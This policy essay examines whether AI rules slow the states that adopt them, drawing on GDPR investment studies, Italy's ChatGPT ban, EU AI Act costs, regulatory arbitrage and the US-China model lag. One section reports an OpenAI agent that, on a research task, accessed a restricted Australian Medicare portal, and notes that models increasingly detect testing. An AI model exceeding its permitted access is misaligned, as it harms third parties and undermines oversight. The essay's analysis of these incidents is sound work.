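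How much rules burden developers should be the easiest of these questions to investigate, because several jurisdictions already have rules. Opponents of regulation assume that the burden is heavy enough to change who leads, while Abiri thinks that well-designed rules are a light burden and sometimes even help. Both could be right about different rules. Having to report accidents may take a few employees' time, whereas a long approval process could delay a model for months.

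## Do AI rules slow the states that adopt them?

AI rules can disadvantage a state in four ways. Companies spend money and staff time on compliance. They may launch products later there, so people wait for tools that others already use. Investors may put their money elsewhere, which leaves the state with fewer new companies. Developers may also do frontier research more slowly, which delays the next generation of models.

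The burdens that AI rules impose affect national power very differently, though opponents of regulation tend to call them all "slowing down". Slower frontier research directly shortens a state's lead. Lost investment takes years to matter, but it can eventually decide whether a state has an AI industry at all. A late launch hurts the customers who wait, but the developer can keep training. For example, the security assessment that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot applied to its public release and did not forbid Baidu to keep improving the model. Compliance spending matters little to national power if the companies are rich, but more if they are young and short of money.

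Economists can't observe the same economy both with and without a law, so they look for *natural experiments*, in which a rule suddenly affects one group but not a similar one. The most useful ones for this question come from the EU's privacy law and from a month in 2023 when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, though neither involved rules on frontier safety.

### Investment and apps after the GDPR

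The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives EU residents rights over their personal data, requires companies to protect that data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It applies to any company that handles this data, wherever the company is based.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. They used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the United States from the change in the EU and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that rely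 heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The amounts raised also fell, according to the abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom cannot be the whole explanation.

The data cover less than a year under the law, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. The comparison also double counts money that investors moved from Europe to America, because it is both a loss in Europe and a gain in America. This exaggerates how much Europe lost, but the widening gap is what matters to a government worried about its position relative to rivals.

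Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, added a third comparison, between industries that depend more and less on data, because a general slump in European investment should have hit both. They found that financing rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the other groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to finance a company alone. Lead investors evaluate young companies and organise their funding, so Europe has to replace that work as well as the money.

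The evidence on apps is more dramatic but less certain. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps used to leave the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Over a third of the available apps left around that time, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. Many of the apps that were never released would have found users, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

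A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and began its first large clear-out in 2018. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 on one day in March, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no comparable fall in 2018.

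Janßen and colleagues concede that they have no proper control group, because the law affected developers all over the world. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Google's clear-out doesn't easily explain two of their findings. Apps that asked for sensitive personal information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not, and the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

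The fall in new apps is therefore more convincing evidence against the GDPR than the mass disappearance, but it began before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the GDPR, as the study assumes, or the app market may have been maturing.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The company restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. The episode shows what a country loses when its workers suddenly go without an AI product, and that loss is also the main harm from a delayed launch.

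*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It found that, for two business days, Italy's ChatGPT ban cut the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a software release on a given day by about half, from roughly 2.4 percent. The paper concluded that Italian output fell by about 50 percent, but broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change.

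Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample of over 36,000 people. They found that losing ChatGPT had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, though this group did slightly less routine work, such as fixing simple faults. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 made many programming mistakes that beginners failed to notice.

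Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, criticised the earlier study's window of four working days on each side of the ban as too short. They examined 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italian programmers' productivity fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 percent more. Beginners gained the most in productivity from having ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's result.

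This study's longer window is an advantage because software projects take weeks. However, its productivity measure counts new projects, code changes and proposed changes, and does not cover code quality. Many Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that stayed available. The studies agree that there was no lasting collapse. Programmers now rely on AI far more than they did in April 2023, so a similar ban today would probably reduce productivity by more than 6 percent.

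Investors also reacted to the ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the less exposed ones, and smaller and younger companies lost more. Share prices had not recovered two months after the service returned, perhaps because investors expected further restrictions.

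The 9 percent figure does not measure a loss for the whole Italian economy. The same researchers found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market, although they warn that such an effect is hard to measure. The ban may have protected older companies and shifted value to them from competitors that used AI. A later version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, who issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban.

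### From privacy law to frontier safety

The GDPR applies to almost every company with customers in the EU, including two-person start-ups. Legal advice and paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a law with no size threshold burdens new companies most. The investment studies are consistent with this, since investment fell most among young ventures. Frontier rules mostly apply to a handful of large developers, and a rule that applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above $500 million in revenue, spares new companies almost entirely.

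The GDPR also restricts something that many companies sell. An app that earns money from targeted advertising loses revenue if its users refuse to share their data. By contrast, a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities does not restrict what the developer sells unless the test reveals a reason not to release the model.

The privacy studies are a better guide to the AI Act's "high-risk" duties, which cover products such as recruitment software. Those duties apply to many smaller suppliers and require documentation and ongoing checks, much as the GDPR does. The Act's rules on training data are an intermediate case, because they apply to all suppliers of general-purpose models but mainly require disclosure.

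The GDPR could also lead one to underestimate how much some frontier rules would slow companies. It never required a company to get an official's permission before launching an app. A licensing system for frontier models would, and the delay would then depend on how fast the officials worked. According to sources that Abiri cites, ERNIE Bot waited months for the Chinese government's assessment, but most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork had become standard. The first companies to go through a new procedure may therefore wait much longer than later ones.

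### Products that reach Europe late

Europeans sometimes wait longer for AI products. Google's chatbot Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023, more than three months after its first launch. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT in Britain but not in the EU, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Jackson (2025) reported in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* that by April 2025 Google, Meta and Apple had all postponed AI products in the EU because of legislation. Jackson also reported the view that Europe accepts such delays in exchange for privacy and safety.

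The most prominent case of 2026 involves a competition law and has little to do with AI safety. Apple announced in June that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's new software. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) found no date for a later launch. European owners of Apple's computers and watches would still get the assistant. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which obliges the largest technology companies to open their platforms to rivals. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple had given the same reason for a delay that year.

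Apple argues that the DMA would force it to let rival assistants read messages, open files and make purchases on a user's phone, according to eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute*. The Commission wants to give users and businesses more choice, according to Digital Watch's *Apple delays Siri AI rollout on iOS and iPadOS in EU*. Both can be right, since a phone that offers more choice may also be less secure. But Apple is also bargaining. Disappointed customers put pressure on regulators, so a company in a dispute has a reason to hold a product back and blame the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing called the link between Apple's 2024 delay and its stated concerns unclear.

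GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is more systematic, using a dataset of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It confirms that these companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. The analysts had to judge the most likely reason in each case from public sources, often the company's own explanation. Britain is a useful comparison, since it has no law on frontier models and the AI Act cannot be the reason for a delay there.

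Even when a law does delay a launch, it does not necessarily weaken the state where the developer works. If an American company launches a model in Europe three months late, the delay mainly hurts the EU, whose businesses lose some productivity. The company loses some European sales, but the United States keeps its lead and its businesses get a head start with the product.

### What the AI Act costs

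In its 2021 impact assessment for the draft AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on complying with the rules for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. That would matter to a supplier with thin profits, but it would rarely keep a product from being made.

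The EU postponed these duties in 2026, citing higher costs that came partly from late technical standards. Until a standard is published, a company has to pay lawyers to guess what it will require, and may have to redo the work later. Governments can avoid this part of the cost through better timing, without weakening the rule itself.

The 2021 estimate does not cover the duties on frontier developers, which legislators added later. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover employs 200 people on these duties at €250,000 each. It would spend €50 million, or 0.25 percent of its turnover. A start-up with €5 million in turnover that needed two such people would spend 10 percent. With figures like these, a size threshold would protect competition more than a slightly lighter rule for everybody. The larger developer would worry more about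 time than money, especially if its best researchers had to do the testing.

### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work in 2026, and these pauses are the closest thing to a measurement of restraint in frontier AI development. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

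A two-week pause would use up about 8 percent of a six-month lead but half of a one-month lead. A state six months ahead could therefore pause a few times and keep most of its lead. The actual loss was probably less than two weeks, because neither company stopped all research and engineers could prepare other work in the meantime.

These pauses are still a poor guide to longer ones. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, so they could limit how much they lost in a way that a legal order might not allow. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, with no fixed end. AP reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. When a pause depends on solving a problem, no one can know in advance how long it will last or how much the company will lose.

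### Can rules help innovation?

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford argues that Europe fell behind mainly because its capital markets are fragmented and skilled people face obstacles to moving where companies need them, not because it regulates. Abiri summarises her as arguing that Europe's digital laws have not reduced total venture funding or patenting. Bradford adds that a single EU law can save companies money if the alternative is 27 national ones.

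Her explanation fits the history, since Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect. It is also compatible with the 26 percent fall in deals, because total European funding can grow, but more slowly than it would have without the law. A law can also widen an existing gap. If European start-ups already struggle to raise money, they may find the same legal bill harder to pay than their American competitors do.

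Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed innovation up, but his figures are weaker than they look. For the 67 percent figure from the NIST pilot, he cites a summary report from May 2024, but the web address he gives is for NIST's general page on the framework. A reader cannot tell from this how many companies took part or who selected them. Even a perfect survey of this kind would record managers' opinions and would not compare their companies' speed with that of companies that did not use the framework.

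His figures on British financial technology have a firmer basis, a 2020 working paper by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*. A *regulatory sandbox* lets selected companies test new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Companies that entered the British sandbox raised 15 percent more capital than those that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. However, the regulator chose the participants, so investors may have treated selection as a sign of quality, which would mean less if every company were selected. The study shows that companies benefit when a regulator helps them through existing rules, but it doesn't compare countries with and without rules.

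Abiri also points out that European AI investment grew by 80 percent in 2024, despite the AI Act. But none of the Act's main duties applied that year. Investors may have anticipated the duties and invested anyway, which would be mildly reassuring, but the figure cannot show how companies fare once the duties apply.

### The likely size of the drag

Duties to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents probably cost a large frontier developer a fraction of a percent of its revenue and delay each model by at most a few weeks. Confidence in this estimate is only moderate because no study has measured these effects directly. The estimate would be too low if testing took up scarce researchers or computing power, or if officials had to approve every release and were short of staff. A delay of a few weeks might erase a lead of similar length if the rival faced no similar duty, but it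 would not erase a lead of many months.

Broad rules that also apply to start-ups are more expensive. The fall in European venture deals after the GDPR is the best-supported result in this literature, at least for the first year, and AI rules of similar breadth could plausibly have a similar effect. How long such an effect lasts is much less certain. A government that fears falling behind would therefore do better to exempt small companies and publish its standards on time than to drop safety tests for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

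## Where do companies, models and harms go when rules differ?

AI companies can respond to differences between national rules in two opposite ways. One is *regulatory arbitrage*, which means moving an activity, or its legal seat, to a jurisdiction with weaker rules. The other is to follow one large market's rules everywhere because a single standard is preferable, which spreads those rules abroad and is called the *Brussels effect*. Where arbitrage dominates, a strict state loses companies and gains little safety, but where the Brussels effect dominates, its rules also benefit people far beyond its borders. A company can also do both, by moving what is easy to move and following the strict rules in the rest of its business.

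### Moving to weaker rules

Arbitrage begins when a state adopts a rule that delays a company's work or raises its expenses. The company compares this burden with the drawbacks of doing the same work elsewhere, including any customers and staff it would lose, and moves if the drawbacks are smaller. Other states may then relax their own rules to attract or keep companies. Arbitrage has then become a *race to the bottom*, in which each state weakens its rules because it fears losing ground to others that do so.

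How easily a developer can escape a rule depends on which part of its business the rule covers. It can change its legal seat with paperwork, even if its staff stay where they are. Hosting (running a finished model for users) is also fairly easy to move, because the developer can copy the model to a data centre in another country. Training is harder to move, since it needs huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. A developer cannot move its customers, so if a law applies to sales, it has to comply, evade the law or give up the market.

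The AI Act applies to sales in this way. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some see its territorial reach as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating themselves or their models. But *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites research by Yew and colleagues, who expect companies to exploit the Act's geographical limits to keep serving European customers while avoiding its requirements.

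### Exporting strict rules

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, build on Anu Bradford's work and distinguish two forms of the Brussels effect. In the *de facto* form, companies change the products they sell outside the EU. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy EU law. The *de facto* form is more likely under five conditions:

- The market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
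- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect.
- Its regulators are able to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if the rules make products dearer or less useful.
- Separate versions for different markets cost more than one version for all.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a company would spend €20 million a year maintaining a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. It will sell the EU version everywhere if doing so would cost it €10 million a year in lost profits abroad, but it will make two versions if the loss would be €50 million.

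Separate versions for different markets cost much more when a rule affects decisions made early in development than when a company can comply by changing a setting for European users. A developer that tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in Ohio. A rule about labels on AI-generated images spreads less readily, because the company can switch the labels off outside Europe.

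Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast before the AI Act passed, and the evidence for it since then is modest. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined data on 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Even that may overstate the effect, since a foreign company that sells in the EU has reason to mention the Act whether or not it changes anything at home. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe.

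Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act, while many more imitated the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reported that Peru had two laws modelled on the Act but perhaps too little oversight to make them work, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold combine the two forces in a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates this or enforces harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship rules.

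Many governments play this game at once, and they compete for investment while they play. The result could be any of four worlds:

- *Multiple local regimes:* States keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- *Harmonisation:* States agree on common rules, or recognise each other's.
- *Unilateral imposition:* One large market sets the standard for all, as the EU did when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide.
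- *Global fragmentation:* Rules differ so much that companies must build separate products or abandon some countries.

If a government tolerates evasion of its rules, it encourages companies to exploit the differences between countries. If it closes every gap, companies have to adapt their products to each country and lose the savings of serving the whole world with one model. According to ProMarket, this hurts small firms most, because only large ones can afford to be present everywhere. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects this dilemma to push states with similar interests into clubs with common rules. But he also expects high stakes and conflicting interests to create resistance to such clubs, which pushes states towards isolation.

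Lancieri and his co-authors forecast "strategic fragmentation" in the short to medium term, and consider both global harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely. They expect states to insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as in computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where the benefit is clear. The record since 2025 is more mixed. California, New York and South Korea have all adopted duties for frontier developers that partly overlap with the EU's, so a developer can reuse some of its safety work. The paper's framework also fits almost any outcome, so it is more useful for showing what each player can do next than for predicting the result.

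### Trained in one country, sold in another

Australia's dispute over copyright shows how a company can avoid a rule and keep its customers. The government refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models, and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But a country's copyright law generally applies only within its borders, so a developer can train its model abroad, under another country's law, and sell the finished model to Australians.

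The Australian government would prefer companies to train frontier models in Australia because it believes this would give authorities more "access and influence" with them, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that Australian agencies get early access to frontier models trained in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants companies that train in Australia to pay for Australian content and account for the data they use, which would give them another reason to train elsewhere.

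In the game's terms, Australia tolerates the evasion because the next step would be risky. That step would be to make payment a condition of selling a model in Australia, wherever it was trained. The EU already applies its own, milder copyright duties to models sold there, wherever they were trained. But the EU has about 450 million people and Australia fewer than 30 million, so a company's threat to leave Australia is more believable.

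On safety, by contrast, the committee suggested that laboratories training abroad could meet the same requirements as those training in Australia, with help from the international network of AI safety institutes. This is a small example of the clubs that Lancieri describes, and it would remove the advantage of training elsewhere, at least for companies that want to do business in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their AI agents, which would cost them far less than licences for training data.

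### How much has moved so far

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to another country to escape an AI law. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions, but he gives no example. Lancieri and his co-authors say only that President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 may invite companies to shift operations to the United States.

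Companies have mostly changed where and when they sell. They have launched products late in the EU, made European versions and occasionally left a market. Moving model development to another country is a much bigger step, and the AI Act would still apply to the developer's European sales.

Other digital businesses have less to move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains why start-ups that raised money by selling digital tokens had an incentive to leave the United States when its regulators signalled stricter enforcement in 2017. They sold worldwide over the internet, so relocating probably cost them little. Small AI companies that build on other firms' models resemble these start-ups more than OpenAI does.

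Counts of companies that move would also miss some relocation, such as when an entrepreneur founds a company in San Francisco instead of Paris. The relative fall in European venture deals after the GDPR is compatible with a slow shift of this kind. The binding rules on frontier models are also so new that companies have had little time to react.

### Who bears the damage

An AI system can harm people in other states even if no company relocates. Such harm is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders. As an invented example, suppose a state is deciding whether to allow a risky AI system that would bring its own companies and citizens benefits worth 100. The expected damage is 150, of which 40 falls at home and 110 abroad. The state gains 60 by allowing the system, while the world loses 50. If the state had to pay for the foreign damage, it would forbid the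 system or require safeguards. The calculation would change if foreigners also benefited from the system.

In practice they do gain, but very unequally. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country where few people use AI can still suffer a cyberattack by an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues also found that most measures to manage AI risk remain voluntary, and warn that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested. A government that relies on tests in the developer's home country therefore gets less protection than it may think.

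Many governments would also struggle to respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. About a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had such arrangements for warning other countries and sharing cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even well-governed states stay exposed because they share data flows, infrastructure and supply chains with the rest.

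### The OpenAI agent in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent retrieved some non-public information, including internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

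The Australian government learned of the incident almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not notify Australia until 10 September. It then emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

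The company had broken no Australian rule by waiting, because notification was voluntary. California's law does require reports of critical incidents, but to California officials. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The timing was awkward because Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16.

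Prosecution would be difficult. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but these offences require intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have either. A prosecutor would have to attribute intention or knowledge to the company, even though the agent's operator neither ordered nor foresaw what it did. In November, the Australian Federal Police said nobody had formally reported a crime and they had not opened a criminal investigation.

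The government now plans a law for 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents rapidly and give access to independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce it. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. A court would examine the company's precautions and would not need to decide whether the model intended harm. The parliamentary committee recommends barring regulators from using compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to hide incidents, but might also weaken the deterrent against causing them.

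These measures would give Australia earlier warning and some leverage over companies that do business there. They would do little about a foreign developer that has no Australian customers but whose agents could reach the same portal. Only the state where that developer works could require it to contain its agents before the test began.

### One permissive state is enough

A developer that hosts its own model can correct it or cut off a user. It gives up that control if it releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* notes that such models are freely accessible anywhere, which makes it harder to hold anyone legally accountable. For example, EU officials can order a developer to recall a model, but the order will not delete copies on computers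 in other countries.

Whether a capability spreads therefore depends on the most permissive state that has a developer able to build it. Suppose five states have such a developer, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of letting its developer publish the capability. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so there is about a 41 percent chance that the capability spreads to everyone. Adding a sixth, equally cautious state would raise that to 47 percent.

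Strict states keep some influence. They can regulate companies that offer the model to their citizens, and large models need expensive hardware. Open models also usually trail the best closed ones, which gives governments some time to prepare.

States without frontier developers may still welcome open release. The Australian committee heard that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access to advanced models, even when the supplier is a close ally. It recommends support for adapting models with public parameters, because nobody abroad can withdraw a model that Australians already have on their own computers.

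## Does a state lose power by restraining AI while a rival races?

How much power a state loses through restraint depends on how far ahead it is and how much that lead matters. A delay of a few weeks matters little to a state that is years ahead, and may matter little to one that is only months ahead if rivals soon acquire the same abilities anyway. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Most states have no lead to lose, and their problem is dependence on models that other states control.

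### How far China trails the United States

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Many newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. This nearly amounts to comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. A Chinese company could keep a better model closed, although Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1) scored slightly lower than Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 (151.6) on Epoch AI's list in May.

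In the same month, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Under this lenient rule, an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. If it actually had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

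A rough cross-check also gives a lag longer than four months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. Four months is probably an underestimate for two further reasons that Epoch AI mentions. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

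Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills, which bear directly on security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on these tasks. The longer figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because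 it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and it warns against applying either result to other skills.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of abilities and finds somewhat longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. The newest cyber estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, so the pattern extends beyond hacking.

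These measurements fit an earlier guess by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, it "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up. MIRI considers six months too little time to make superintelligence safe, while a government worried about China would see those months as a lead it had given up.

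### Why some reports put China almost level

The gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figures Abiri cites come from the previous year's edition and stop at February 2025.

A small difference in scores can still take months to close. On Epoch AI's index, the 8-point gap is only about 5 percent of the leading model's score, yet the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far. Stanford's percentages use a different scale, so they can't be converted into months this way, but a model that is almost level with another in score may still be half a year behind it.

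The estimates in months also have a limitation, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago a closed model reached 51, but they do not predict how long open models will take to reach 60. AISI makes a similar point about two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In July, nobody knew whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

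Followers may also catch up partly by copying the leader's models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspect Z.ai trained its GLM-5.2 model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If followers rely on copying, a pause in America would slow them too, because they would have no newer American models to copy. The American lead would then shrink by less than a month for each month of the pause.

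### Subtracting a safety delay from the lead

The table shows how much of the American lead would remain if all American developers stopped work completely and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, assuming an initial lead of four to seven months (AISI's range).

| Length of the halt | If the lead was 4 months | If the lead was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
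| 6 months | China leads by 2 months | 1 month |

A one-month halt leaves the United States ahead whichever estimate of its lead is right. A six-month halt might end that lead, and no government could be sure beforehand, because the estimates differ by more than the lead that would remain. A cautious government would therefore be wise to plan with the lower estimate.

But most safety rules delay a release without stopping work on the next model, so a month of testing before each release sets the developer back one month in total, however many models it releases. If a rule instead stopped *training* for a month for each model, the delays would add up. A leader training two models a year would fall back two months a year and lose a four-month lead in two years.

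These calculations also assume that public releases reveal who is ahead. A leader that keeps its best models for internal use has a longer lead than the tests show. The rival could also be holding back its best models, which is harder for a foreign government to find out.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Supporters of racing care so much about a few months because they expect the winner to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defines this as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Supporters expect AI systems that can do nearly all human work to speed up research and production, making the state that controls them so much richer and more technologically advanced that no other state could resist it militarily.

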